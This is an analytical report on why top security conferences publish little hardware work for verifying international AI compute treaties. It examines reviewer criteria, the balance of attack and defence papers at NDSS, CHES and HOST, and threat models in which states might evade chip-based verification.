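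Acceptance rates also vary by subject. AI security drew the most submissions at NDSS in 2025 but did not have the highest acceptance rate. "Trustworthy Computing", a natural label for work on attestation, had the second-highest rate of any topic. This is only mildly encouraging, because a small topic can reach a high rate with a handful of papers. Still, authors who can choose their label would probably do better to avoid the AI one.

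EURECOM found that only 4% of papers accepted at the four conferences in 2022 came from teams in which nobody had published there before. Without knowing how many such teams submitted, we can't tell whether reviewers are hard on newcomers or newcomers seldom submit. Much of the work on AI verification comes from people who haven't published at these conferences, and they would benefit from an experienced co-author from hardware security.

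### What reviewers say they look for

*Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system* (2022), by Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues, provides the best evidence on how committee members judge papers. It was the first interview study of peer review in computer security. The researchers listed the 585 people who had served on the committees of top security conferences between 2015 and 2019, then picked 70 at random from the 313 who had served at least twice. They interviewed the 21 who agreed, 12 of whom had chaired a committee. The interviews, held between November 2019 and March 2020, averaged 45 minutes.

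Nobody seems to have repeated the study on a larger scale. Doupé, one of its authors, still relied on the same interviews in his 2025 talk.

When Soneji and colleagues asked which criteria they used, 19 of the 21 named novelty. No other answer came from even half of them:

| Criterion | Reviewers who named it (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Novelty | 19 |
| Correctness | 9 |
| A complete, self-contained evaluation | 7 |
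| Good writing | 6 |
| Relevance to the conference and its audience | 4 |
| Practicality | 3 |
| Impact | 3 |

Some reviewers took novelty to mean a new problem, and others a new solution, a new method or simply a surprise. One reviewer did not need a paper to be the first in its area, as long as it offered a new insight into a new or known problem. Treaty verification is well placed by that standard, since almost any competent paper on it would address a problem new to the reviewers.

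The low counts for practicality and impact are only weak evidence that reviewers undervalue designers' work, which is valuable mainly if somebody uses it. The question was open-ended, so a reviewer who didn't mention practicality may still care about it. The sample is also tiny. Even if the 21 participants were a perfect random sample, three mentions would be compatible with anything from about 3% to 36% of all reviewers, and more than two-thirds of the people invited did not take part. Novelty's first place is more trustworthy, because its lead over everything else is too large to be chance.

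The reviewers gave 16 criteria for judging a paper and 52 "red flags" that could get one rejected. Soneji and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have a clearer idea of why to reject a paper than why to accept one. Two interviewees said from experience that when a conference accepts so few papers, reviewers can slip into looking for reasons to reject them. I don't think the two counts add much support for this, because several of the red flags are near-duplicates (bad writing, incomprehensible writing and bad grammar count separately) and a question about red flags invites specific answers.

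How reviewers treat papers outside their own area matters more here. Four interviewees said they would do their best with a high-level review, since they could not learn the background in the time available. Two others, both former chairs, thought that getting such a paper almost certainly meant it did not belong at the conference and had reached them only because somebody had to review it. Reviewers frequently reject these papers and suggest another venue.

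If many reviewers think this way, a new subject will have trouble at first because it is nobody's core area, but two people out of 21 are too few to show that many do. Authors can also reduce the risk by choosing topic labels that get their paper assigned to reviewers who know the underlying technique, such as covert channels or attestation.

Only two of the 21 reviewers listed hardware security among their interests. One wanted work to be evaluated from every angle, including performance and security. The other complained that papers often present an attack or a countermeasure and ignore the state of the art. Neither comment is specific to hardware, and the study can't show whether hardware reviewers as a group have different preferences. The study also records what reviewers say they do, which may differ from how they vote.

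A more recent account gives more weight to the threat model. mohannadcse reviewed 20 papers for S&P 2026, of which the conference accepted two. Many of the others reported real vulnerabilities but lacked a precise research question, a sound method or a careful threat model. Many authors treated the threat model as a formality. One person's batch of 20 is a weak basis for generalising, but "not mentioning the attack model" was also among the red flags in the interviews.

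### Two verification papers under these criteria

The following analysis uses the criteria from the interviews to consider how reviewers might judge the two most detailed engineering papers of 2026, one on a gateway by Cankaya and colleagues and the other on GPU probes by Monfared and colleagues. It does not draw on actual reviews of either paper.

| Criterion | Gateway | GPU probes |
|---|---|---|
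| Novelty | Credit: a new problem, with two sides that distrust each other. Red flag: many of the parts are familiar. | Credit: a new use for known puzzles. Red flag: a reviewer might call it incremental. |
| Correctness | Credit: the paper calculates its own leaks. Red flag: a determined state could still smuggle out a model within days. | Credit: cheap checks catch wrong answers. Red flag: the acceptance rule ignores those answers, which a cheat could exploit. |
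| Evaluation | Credit: detailed estimates of leakage and storage. Red flag: there is only a slow software simulation. | Credit: measurements on real GPUs. Red flag: nobody tried to cheat, and there are no error rates. |
| Relevance | Credit: covert channels are a standard security topic. Red flag: the stated goal is compliance. | Credit: timing measurements are familiar in hardware security. Red flag: the paper disclaims full resistance to an adversary. |
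| Practicality | Credit: storing the traffic would be cheap. Red flag: the scheme needs inspectors and an agreement. | Credit: the probes run on existing chips. Red flag: the memory probe fills most of the GPU's memory. |
| Impact | Large if states sign an agreement, small otherwise. | Similar, though a domestic regulator could also use the probes. |

The gateway paper's weakest point is its evaluation. Citing earlier devices that cleaned traffic fast enough can answer doubts about the gateway's speed, but a reviewer who wants evidence on performance as well as security would probably still ask for a prototype. The paper's main strength is its threat model, which sets out what each side wants and could try, and traces the consequences down to the numbers in a packet header.

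Monfared and colleagues have the measurements that the gateway lacks, but they never test their GPU probes against the opponent they assume. A security reviewer would want someone to spend a few weeks trying to fool the memory probe, and would want to know its false-alarm rate. The interviewees' red flags include testing a system only under conditions that suit it, and I think this is the objection most likely to get the paper rejected.

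These objections would apply equally to a design for protecting a bank. Authors could meet most of them by doing more engineering and hiring someone to attack the design, which takes time and money but doesn't require reviewers to change their minds about treaties. Authors can't meet the objections under relevance and practicality this way, because they can't produce a signed agreement. Few of the interviewees named either criterion, so a well-executed paper might be accepted despite these objections. If a paper has other weaknesses, though, they give a sceptical reviewer an easy additional reason to reject it.

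### Have the calls opened up to new kinds of work?

Half of the ten works in the census are surveys, and the academic format that best suits a survey is the SoK paper, short for "systematization of knowledge". All three publishers invite them. IEEE judges SoK papers by how they treat existing work, so they need no new results, but it wants them to cover "an established, major research area". Treaty verification is not yet one, and it can hardly become one without papers. USENIX asks for new perspectives on a major area. IACR asks only that the paper cover a particular area and add significant value beyond earlier work, so CHES is the most open of the three by these stated criteria.

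An author could meet the stricter wording by systematising an established area, such as remote attestation or tamper-resistance, and asking which of its methods would still work when the attacker is a state that owns the building. That would be an ordinary SoK paper by the conferences' standards, and treaty designers could use the answer.

USENIX Security also briefly invited papers on meta-science, the study of research itself. USENIX introduced the topic in its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) for the 2025 symposium. The topic covered research methods, ethics, replication and peer review, and USENIX asked for contributions that would influence how people do research. A study of why the field publishes so little on treaties would have suited it well, though a new verification device would not. USENIX removed the topic a year later. It kept replication as a special type of submission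 for 2026, but has dropped that too for 2027.

The lasting change concerns artifacts, which are the code, data and other materials behind a paper. For 2025, USENIX began to expect authors to share artifacts by default after acceptance. For 2026, it wanted them available at submission so that reviewers could use them, and it made final acceptance depend on a check that they were available. The statistics page *USENIX Security* shows that the number of artifacts that went through evaluation rose from 37 in 2020 to 142 in 2024, then to 394 in 2025, when sharing became the default. About half of the 2025 artifacts earned the separate, optional badge for working as described.

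This rule should suit treaty verification better than most secretive technologies. If neither state trusts the other's equipment, both need to inspect the design, so publishing it does little harm. Authors may withhold material that would help attackers, provided they explain why. But a working simulation is much easier to share than a tamper-evident box, so the rule slightly favors projects that exist mainly as software.

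Other changes are smaller. USENIX has added scientific rigour to its criteria for judging papers. It has also dropped "Attacks with novel insights, techniques, or results", which was a separate topic in its call for 2025, while IEEE kept the same entry for S&P 2026. The magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*, which is separate from the symposium, invited articles for a 2027 special issue on real-world impact beyond publications. An essay on what treaty negotiators need from chip designers might suit that issue.

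Authors who don't want to satisfy a review committee have usually turned to preprints, and three of the ten works in the census first appeared that way. This is now harder for surveys and research agendas. In October 2025 the computer-science section of arXiv, the field's main preprint server, announced that it would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. Papers presenting new experiments and designs are unaffected. A policy institute can still put a survey on its own website, but the survey may need to pass peer review before it can go on arXiv.

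## Do top venues favour attacks over designs?

Among AI security papers cited in reviews of the field, attack papers outnumber defence papers by about two to one at security venues. At CHES and HOST, the specialist hardware venues, designs slightly outnumber attacks. Both figures exclude rejected papers, so they don't measure how reviewers treat the two kinds of paper.

### The count in AI security

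Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, took 16 SoK papers on AI security and privacy and sorted the works they cite by main contribution. Attack papers found, improved or tested ways of exploiting a weakness, and defence papers prevented, detected or limited such exploits. Zhang left out surveys, datasets and papers that did both equally. After removing duplicates, 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers remained, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio varied a lot between venues:

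| Where the cited papers appeared | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | 1.95 |
| All security venues (189 attacks, 90 defences) | 2.10 |
| All AI venues (332 attacks, 297 defences) | 1.12 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |

AI venues differ among themselves too. At CVPR, a computer-vision conference, the ratio was 4.64.

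Zhang takes the agreement among the four security conferences as a sign that security research in general favours attacks. That is a reasonable guess, but the mix of submissions could explain the numbers just as well. If two-thirds of the AI-security papers submitted to these conferences were attacks, committees with no preference would accept about twice as many attacks as defences. The counts also depend on which papers the 16 reviews cite, and a review of ways to steal a model will mostly cite attacks. Zhang acknowledges that the counts reflect how these reviews present the field, which may differ from what the field has produced.

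The ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews are included. A review of black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send inputs to a model and look at the outputs, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. A review of certified robustness, meaning mathematical guarantees that small changes to an input won't change a model's answer, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. All 16 bibliographies together, with duplicates included, list 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40 to 1. Without the black-box review the ratio falls to 1.10, and without the certified-robustness review it rises to 1.92.

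The contrast between security venues and AI venues has the same weakness. Much of the work on certified robustness appears at machine-learning conferences. If all 162 of those defence papers came from AI venues, excluding them would raise the AI ratio from 1.12 to about 2.5, which is higher than the ratio for security venues. If the 172 black-box attack papers also came from AI venues, excluding both groups would give a ratio of about 1.2. Zhang doesn't break the venue counts down by review, so the published figures can't show how much of the contrast comes from subject matter, but somebody could check using the underlying data, which are public.

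Zhang also counted papers in other surveys and averaged the attack-to-defence ratios for 15 of them, getting 2.15. Averaging ratios gives a lot of weight to lopsided surveys. Pooling the papers from the same 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, or 1.7 to 1. The average also omits a survey on machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model) that cites 14 attacks and 68 defences. Including it lowers the pooled ratio to 1.45, so attacks still outnumber defences, but by less than Zhang's average suggests.

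Only one of the 16 SoK papers is mainly about hardware. In it, Horváth and colleagues review ways to copy a neural network by taking physical measurements of the chip that runs it, and they cite 70 attacks and 16 defences. This is weak evidence about hardware security in general, because the paper's subject is itself a kind of attack.

### Designs and attacks at CHES and HOST

CHES has always published efficient implementations of cryptography as well as attacks on them, so there was reason to expect a different balance there. The count below covers three complete lists of papers: the last of the four issues in dblp's *IACR Transactions on Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems, Volume 2024*, the 2025 symposium in dblp's *HOST 2025*, and the 2026 symposium in IEEE HOST's *HOST 2026 Program*. (dblp is an online bibliography of computer science.)

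The papers are sorted by title alone. Attack papers include those that improve a method of breaking systems, and design papers include new implementations of cryptographic or security functions. The third group contains testing tools, mathematical models, measurements, and papers that seem to mix attack and defence evenly.

| List | Papers | Design | Attack | Other | Attacks per design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
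| TCHES 2024, issue 4 | 26 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 0.80 |
| HOST 2025 | 42 | 20 | 15 | 7 | 0.75 |
| HOST 2026 | 39 | 19 | 15 | 5 | 0.79 |

Titles can mislead, and another reader would probably group a few papers differently. But even if every paper in the third group counted as an attack, the ratios would be 1.6, 1.1 and 1.05, all well below the 2.1 that Zhang found for AI papers at security venues. Much of the third group is closer to defence. Five of its eight papers from TCHES offer ways to prove or check that a circuit resists attack.

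IACR's list of shared artifacts is less complete but supports the same conclusion. Only about 10 of its 60 TCHES papers from 2026 present attacks. The list may undercount attacks, because code for a fast cipher is easier to share than a laboratory set-up.

So the claim that top venues prefer attacks looks wrong, at least as a description of what the two specialist venues publish. It could still be right for hardware papers at USENIX Security and IEEE S&P, which these lists don't cover.

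Of the ten designs in the 2024 TCHES issue, five mainly make cryptographic calculations faster or smaller. The other five rely on masking, which splits a secret into random shares so that an attacker who measures only a few of them learns nothing. None of the ten describes a monitoring device or a protective enclosure. A reviewer can judge a faster implementation by running and timing it, and can judge a masking scheme partly by checking a proof. A treaty device would be much harder to assess, so CHES may not be as open to papers on one as it is to other designs.

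HOST's designs are more varied, and a few closely resemble verification devices, so the conference does accept the kind of engineering that treaty verification needs. The 2026 programme includes an attestation scheme for industrial controllers, a way to identify memory chips by their pattern of bit errors, and a system for distributing chip designs among parties who don't trust each other. In 2025 Paul and Zuzak presented a method for checking a neural network's integrity from a chip's power consumption while the network runs, and a verifier might want to do something similar.

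HOST's best-paper nominations, by contrast, lean towards attacks. Of the four nominees in the 2026 programme, one recovers data from erased flash memory, another attacks processors with a laser, and a third leaks information from a quantum computer. The fourth covers both attacks and countermeasures for small AI models. None is purely a design, though designs made up about half of the programme. Four papers drawn at random would include no design about 6% of the time, so the result is only suggestive, and it covers a single year. Still, nominations are better evidence of taste than the other counts, because judges choose them from a known pool of papers, which separates the judges' preferences from what authors chose to submit.

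The hardware researchers who have worked on AI governance are the academics best placed to write treaty designs, but they too publish mostly attacks at these venues. Nine papers across the two HOST programmes, all four 2024 issues of TCHES and IACR's 2026 list have an author who also worked on a governance paper in the census or belongs to the Oxford hardware lab. Seven of the nine are attacks, one is a toolkit for handling side-channel measurements, and one is a design, Karabulut and Aysu's masked hardware for the signature scheme FALCON. Perhaps these researchers find attacks easier to publish, or perhaps governance attracts people who are good at breaking chips.

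### Why a design is harder to defend

As Zhang puts it, "defensive claims are implicitly universal, whereas attack claims need only be existential." An attack paper needs only one success that others can repeat, such as extracting a key from a real chip, even if the attack works on only one model of chip. A design paper claims that its design will withstand every attack in the threat model, so a reviewer can refute it with a single counterexample.

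Zhang gives an example from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by sending updates instead of their data. Some attacks reconstruct the data from the updates. They often work best when an update comes from a single training example, which is unusual in practice. An attack paper can report success in that easy case, but a defence also has to work in realistic cases, without making the model much worse.

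An invented example shows how the burden grows. Suppose a design depends on ten independent claims and each has a 0.95 chance of surviving review. The chance that all ten survive is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

An attack paper that makes one claim of the same quality has a chance of 0.95. For the design to match that, each of its ten claims would need a chance of about 0.995.

Cankaya and colleagues' treaty gateway depends on a comparable number of claims. Its hashes must not reveal the traffic, and cleaning the headers must close the hidden channels in them. The design must prevent either side from biasing the random numbers. The optical splitters must expose anything extra the device sends, the re-timing must erase messages hidden in delays, and a hardware version must keep up with a data centre. A failure in any of these would matter to at least one of the two states.

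The arithmetic overstates the problem because claims in the same paper are seldom independent. A careful team tends to get most things right, and in the extreme case where the ten claims are either all right or all wrong, the chance is 0.95 again. Reviewers also forgive some faults or ask for corrections.

The example also leaves out failed attacks, which are common and rarely lead to papers. If half of all attempts to break a chip succeed, the attacker's chance of publishing is 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.48, which is lower than the designer's 0.60. But an attacker may discover within weeks that a target is too hard and move on to another, while a designer may work for a year before a reviewer finds a weak claim.

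Cost adds to the difference. A research group can buy a chip and attack it, and Horváth and colleagues found that relatively accessible equipment was enough to attack neural networks this way. Protecting the same chip may mean redesigning it, and testing the new design in silicon means paying a factory to make it.

Designers can sometimes spread this work over several papers. In TCHES in 2024, Moos, Saha and Standaert argued that a version of masking based on prime numbers resists some fault attacks, in which the attacker deliberately causes errors. In 2026, Moos, Standaert and three colleagues followed up in the same journal with tests of prime-number masking on a manufactured chip. Somebody designing a treaty gateway could do the same, publishing the protocol first and the hardware later, but would have to find reviewers willing to accept the protocol on its own.

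Reviewers also lack a baseline for a new kind of device. Another paper in the 2024 issue reports a new record for the size of a masked circuit that computes SHA-3, a standard hash function. Its title describes a move from the "4x Area Era" to the "3x Area Era", so reviewers can see at once what improved. If a paper reports how much delay a treaty gateway adds to network traffic, reviewers have no earlier gateway to compare it with and no treaty that sets a limit.

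A design can also be broken after it is published. Two of the 15 attack papers on IEEE HOST's 2026 programme break existing countermeasures. One defeats a protection for neural networks, and the other defeats circuits that guard against faults by doing the same calculation several times in parallel. In the first TCHES issue of 2024, listed by dblp, Askeland, Nikova and Nikov attacked circuits meant to detect when somebody tampers with a chip by causing glitches. A treaty enclosure would depend on sensors that do a similar job.

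A mathematical proof gives only partial protection, because a device can be insecure even when the proof is correct if real attackers differ from the one the proof assumes. Masking schemes often come with a proof in the "t-probing model", which assumes that the attacker can read any *t* values inside the circuit exactly and nothing else. A real attacker who measures power consumption gets noisy information about many values at once. In work accepted for CHES 2026 and described in Ruhr University Bochum's *t-Probing (In-)Security*, Dina Hesse and colleagues exploited this kind of gap to attack a scheme proved secure against ten probes, using a single measurement of the device.

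Four of that attack's seven authors had published masking schemes in TCHES in 2024. In this field the same people often build defences and break them, so a broken design isn't necessarily a disgrace. But part of the credit for a design may go to whoever breaks it.

### Are attacks crowding designs out?

It may be right for attacks to come first, because designers have to know what they are defending against. Several recent attacks would be useful to anyone planning treaty verification. One paper at HOST 2026 uses a processor's performance counters to infer whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Some proposals would have a verifier read the same kind of counter to measure how much computing a chip has done, so their designers need to know what else the readings could reveal. Another paper at the symposium examines whether pressure sensors in a ventilation system can pick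 up speech, and one from HOST 2025 shows how to steal secrets by observing a cooling fan. A state that lets a rival install sensors in its data centres would want to know about both.

Zhang replies that this argument gets weaker as a subject matures. Attack papers overtook defence papers around 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021. If the field had only been exploring new threats, the gap should have narrowed as researchers mapped them. It did narrow after 2022, but Zhang attributes this to the delay before reviews cite new work. The reply is persuasive for adversarial examples, where researchers have studied attacks for more than a decade, but less so for treaty verification, because almost nobody has attacked the existing proposals.

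None of the ten works in the census has an attack as its main contribution, though the census would have counted such a paper because it includes works that assess verification methods. This is a problem for the idea that reviewers' taste for attacks explains the shortage of treaty work, since that taste would give ambitious researchers a good reason to break the proposed verification schemes. They could try to fool the GPU memory probe tested by Monfared and colleagues, or find a hidden channel that the gateway misses. Such attacks are probably missing because the schemes aren't in use, so breaking one would affect no product or customers. Researchers do attack commercial trusted execution environments, which many companies already use.

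Zhang also considers whether the bottleneck is deployment. A published defence may go unused because it slows a system down, costs too much or requires new hardware, and another paper wouldn't change that. Companies may also have working defences that they keep to themselves. Nayan and colleagues, who reviewed the theft of AI models from phones and other devices, knew of no industry defence against several kinds of theft. Zhang accepts part of this but argues that private fixes don't add to shared knowledge. That matters a lot for a treaty, because neither state could rely on a protection that only the other side's manufacturers understood.

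Security conferences have also published ambitious hardware designs. Costan, Lebedev and Devadas presented Sanctum at USENIX Security in 2016. It modifies an open processor design to give a protected program its own part of the shared cache, which stops other software from observing the program's memory accesses. Watson and colleagues presented work on CHERI at IEEE S&P in 2015. CHERI replaces ordinary memory addresses with ones that carry hardware-enforced limits on how a program may use them.

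The closest precedent for AI chips is Graviton, a trusted execution environment for GPUs that Volos, Vaswani and Bruno presented in 2018 at OSDI, a leading conference on computer systems. They ran it on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs and emulated the new hardware features in software, so they didn't need to manufacture a chip.

These three successes show that a design can reach a top venue without being a finished product, though they can't show how many similar designs reviewers rejected. They also had some advantages over a treaty device. Sanctum and CHERI mainly defend against malicious software, and Sanctum explicitly leaves out attackers who tamper with the chip. All three were meant for ordinary computers, so a reviewer could easily imagine who would use them. An author who fears that security reviewers prefer attacks could follow Graviton's example and submit to a conference on operating systems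 or computer architecture, since those conferences exist largely to publish designs.

### Could AI-written proofs make designs easier to defend?

Designers can answer a reviewer who suspects a hidden flaw by proving, in a form a computer can check, that there isn't one. Until recently, this took too much work for most projects. The proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI models can now write such proofs, which could make the method practical for many more projects.

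Such proofs could do part of the work of defending a treaty gateway's design. AI could help to prove that the software replaces every header field it should, sends only hashes to the verifier, and uses the jointly generated random numbers in strict order. Suppose, in the earlier example, that proofs raised five of the ten claims from a 0.95 chance of surviving review to 0.999. The chance that all ten survive would then rise from 0.60 to about 0.77, and most of the remaining risk would come from the five unproved claims.

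Several of the gateway's claims would probably be among those five. A proof about software can't establish that an optical splitter works as described, that a factory built the device correctly, or that a data centre has no other way to send data out. Even for software, a proof covers only the properties somebody thought to state, so a program can be proved correct and still leak secrets through the chip's power consumption. Hesse and colleagues' attack on masking is also a warning, because a faster way to write proofs doesn't make the assumptions behind them more realistic.

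Reviewers at the specialist venues are already used to proofs of this kind. IEEE HOST's 2026 programme includes a formal verification of the firmware in a trusted execution environment, and the TCHES papers on IACR's 2026 list include verified implementations of digital signatures. A treaty design with a machine-checked proof would be familiar to these reviewers in that respect, so its authors could use more of their limited pages for the hardware.

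The same tools will also make attacks easier to produce. Trying to prove that software is secure often exposes bugs, and a researcher could write up the more serious ones as attacks. If both kinds of paper become easier to produce, designs may be no more competitive with attacks than they are now. Treaty designs would still benefit, because designers could search for flaws before a reviewer or a hostile state found them.

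## What would a threat model for treaty verification have to say?

Researchers have already published several threat models that cover treaty verification, one of them at a refereed conference. But none of the recent models compared below appears to specify all five of the requirements for a verifier: how large a violation it must catch, how soon, how reliably, with how few false alarms, and with how little leakage of the prover's secrets. Until a model specifies all five, nobody can show that a verification scheme meets its goal or that an attack has defeated it.

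### What a treaty changes

According to Baker and colleagues, people mostly use Confidential Computing to run a program on a cloud provider's machine without letting the provider see the data. In the usual threat model, the attacker controls other software on the machine, possibly including the operating system, and wants to read the customer's data or alter the results. The customer trusts the chip and its designer, which is reasonable because the designer has little to gain from helping a cloud provider attack its customers.

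Under a treaty, the attacker owns the chip. This part of the threat model is familiar to hardware-security researchers, since people have long attacked their own phones to run software that the manufacturer forbids. Jailbreaking iPhones this way was common until the mid-2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones with old software, so a determined vendor can stop ordinary owners.

A state is a much stronger opponent than a company. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) expect that a state could put hundreds of specialists on a secret effort to defeat the hardware, whereas a company could risk telling only a few trusted employees about one. The state could also keep trying for as long as it owned the chips. Designers can seldom repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million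 H100s would cost $120 billion.

The need for secrecy also limits what the state can do. Petrie and Aarne treat the state as a "covert adversary", which cheats only if it expects not to be caught. Each extra specialist it employs might talk, and inspectors might find any device it has opened. A state that openly abandons the treaty doesn't face these risks and could assign thousands of experts to breaking into the devices. A system that only verifies compliance doesn't have to withstand such an attack, because an open breach needs no detecting, but one that also enforces the rules, for example by disabling chips, does.

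This distinction explains an apparent disagreement within the flexHEG series. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls for enclosures that could resist even highly motivated states. In another document in the series, Petrie and Aarne accept tamper evidence for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. A reader who saw only the first document might conclude that treaty verification has to wait for an enclosure that no state can open.

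In ordinary remote attestation, the verifier is the customer, and nobody needs protection from it. A treaty's verifier may be a rival government that wants to steal the prover's models. Baker and colleagues suggest having each test reveal very little, such as "pass" or "fail". A rival might also want to stop the chips from working. Petrie and Aarne consider hidden flaws that shut chips down on a signal, and others that introduce subtle errors to slow down AI development, much as the Stuxnet malware sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. Petrie and colleagues would keep the mechanism that disables a chip separate from the processor that handles outside communication, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

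The verifier may also be unable to trust the chip's maker. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, points out that attestation in today's trusted execution environments ultimately depends on the manufacturer. NIST, the US standards agency, lists malicious circuits and counterfeiting among the risks of relying on foreign factories, the problem that led to the founding of HOST. An honest designer who distrusts the factory can usually at least compare the finished chip with the design. But in the scenarios Baker and colleagues consider, the designer, factory, cloud provider and user may all be working together against the verifier on a government's orders.

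*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines the attacks possible between a chip's design and the end of its manufacture, and concludes that no single countermeasure is enough. An attacker could hide a malicious circuit in a block bought from another company, alter the chemistry of the silicon, or swap the chip inside its package. A software update can't fix any of these. Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, with the most thorough reserved for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm.

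*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the final part of the flexHEG series, suggests using mutual suspicion as part of the design. Each bloc could make its own version of the security processor, and the device would lock if the two versions' outputs differed. The duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip. Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures that guard the other bloc's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. The same swap wouldn't work for the security processor, because its maker could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to restrict the rival's chips.

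Ordinary security designs try to stop an attack, but a treaty may need only a good chance of detecting one in time. Aarne and Petrie calculate that thoroughly testing one device in 1,000 would give a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. The same calculation gives a 99% chance if 5,000 are compromised. A large secret training run needs thousands of chips, so even light inspection would carry a serious risk of exposing a cheat, provided that inspectors can recognise tampering.

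Detection is much less useful against a verifier who spies. Compromising a single device could be enough to steal a model, and catching the thief afterwards wouldn't get the model back. The same equipment may therefore need to detect attacks by the inspected party and prevent attacks by the verifier, which is an unusual requirement for a security design.

### The physical attacks that vendors exclude

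NVIDIA's Confidential Computing shows how much a security claim depends on the attacker it assumes. According to Monfared and colleagues, researchers have recently reverse-engineered its internals and broken its protection in practice, at low cost. NVIDIA had already declared advanced physical attacks and side-channel attacks out of scope. Broadly, the barrier between a protected program and somebody with physical access to the machine failed.

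The researchers and the company can both be right. A large cloud provider guards its buildings and would lose customers if its staff attacked their data, so a vendor can sensibly concentrate on malicious software. Under a treaty, the main suspect is the state that controls the building. If a chip's threat model excludes that state, a signed report from the chip is weak evidence of compliance on its own.

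Intel's and AMD's hardware is vulnerable too. Monfared and colleagues list successful attacks on both companies' trusted execution environments, including some that work by inducing faults. In October 2024, Bellemare described the whole class of products as insecure against physical attacks. One hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken the guarantees of every dedicated security module they obtained. This was one person's impression, but it fits Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related technologies.

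Being able to attack one chip cheaply does not mean a state could break a treaty cheaply. Petrie and Aarne note that the threat depends on how often the modification succeeds, how long it takes, what it costs and how much equipment the attacker can get. A state might need to repeat the attack on thousands of chips without damaging many of them or leaving marks that an inspector would notice. For a treaty, the cost of attacking a thousand chips and the traces left behind would matter more than a single success, and a university laboratory could estimate both.

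Academics who study these attacks assume that the attacker owns the machine, so they have already adopted a large part of the treaty threat model. They do not need to mention a treaty, because cloud customers already care about the result.

### The threat models already written

Much of this work starts from Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed that a verifier track AI chips from the factory onwards and re-run random segments of a declared training run on trusted hardware to see whether the results match. A cheat would defeat the second check by producing convincing records of training that never happened. One check with such a clear failure condition was enough to start the kind of attack and repair that security researchers are good at. Baker and colleagues cite research by Choi and others, also from 2023, on the further tests needed to catch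 fake records.

The table shows how later works describe the attacker's aim and what someone would still need to know before testing whether an attack had succeeded.

| Work | What the attacker wants | What a tester would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | To break the rules using thousands of AI chips for months, undetected | An exact quantity and a deadline |
| Petrie and Aarne | To cheat secretly, defeat enforcement openly, sabotage chips or steal models | The cost at which a state would give up |
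| Monfared and colleagues | To make a busy GPU look available | The attacker's budget and tolerable error rates |
| Ansari | To evade oversight, as a company, a non-state group or a state | How reliably and how soon tampering must show |
| Ilhan and colleagues | To get a compromised chip past design and factory checks | How much assurance is enough for each kind of chip |
| Cankaya and colleagues | As prover, to smuggle out results; as verifier, to steal secrets | The largest acceptable leak in each direction |
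| *How to Catch a GPU* | To keep computing capacity above the threshold out of control | A tolerable rate of misses |

Of the policy reports, the one by Baker and colleagues comes closest to setting a measurable goal. They suggest, for example, that a verifier might accept 90% confidence that a claim is true. They also note that a prover could commit several small violations of different kinds that add up to a large one, and propose lowering the threshold for each kind to allow for this. But they call their definition of "large-scale" imprecise and leave policymakers to set a number.

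*How to Catch a GPU* has the opposite problem, because its criteria for success are absolute. No monitored facility may violate the agreement, and every chip above the threshold must be in a monitored facility. These are sensible goals for a treaty, but a security test can't use them as they stand. A verifier who checks a random sample will always miss some violations, so every affordable scheme would fail the test.

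Petrie and Aarne ask for enough security that most actors would lose more by cheating than they would gain. Governments could reasonably make decisions on that basis, but a laboratory can't measure how much a state would gain by breaking a treaty. One of their 25 design goals is to keep false positives infrequent, but they don't say how infrequent. They do give rough figures for how much the hardware may add to an AI developer's costs: 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulation requires it, and 20% with high-level political support.

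The model in Monfared and colleagues' paper would look the most familiar to a security reviewer. They define four settings according to which parts the verifier can trust:

- The verifier trusts neither the GPU nor the computer that hosts it.
- The verifier trusts only a protected environment on the host.
- The host and the GPU both run in the vendor's confidential mode.
- The verifier trusts the host but not the GPU.

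These settings define trust precisely but the attacker's aims much less precisely. The paper's timing test already ends in "accept" or "reject", so other researchers could complete the threat model by setting error limits and hiring someone to try to beat the test.

Ansari separates attackers by their resources and argues that hardware for a treaty should provide tamper-evident assurance comparable to what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides when it checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The comparison is useful because the IAEA works with stated quantities and deadlines, which the term "tamper-evident" does not specify by itself. For example, a seal that shows signs of tampering only two years after it happens might satisfy the definition but be useless to a verifier.

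Cankaya and colleagues come closest to a complete threat model. They list what each side must be unable to do, and estimate in bits how much information the prover could still smuggle out. Their main requirement is that the prover cannot hide "significant amounts" of information, but what counts as significant depends on what the prover computed. Smuggling out an AI model may take a terabyte, while the answer to an important military question might fit into a few hundred bits. Cankaya and colleagues recognise this gap and suggest further threat modelling of secret work with very small outputs.

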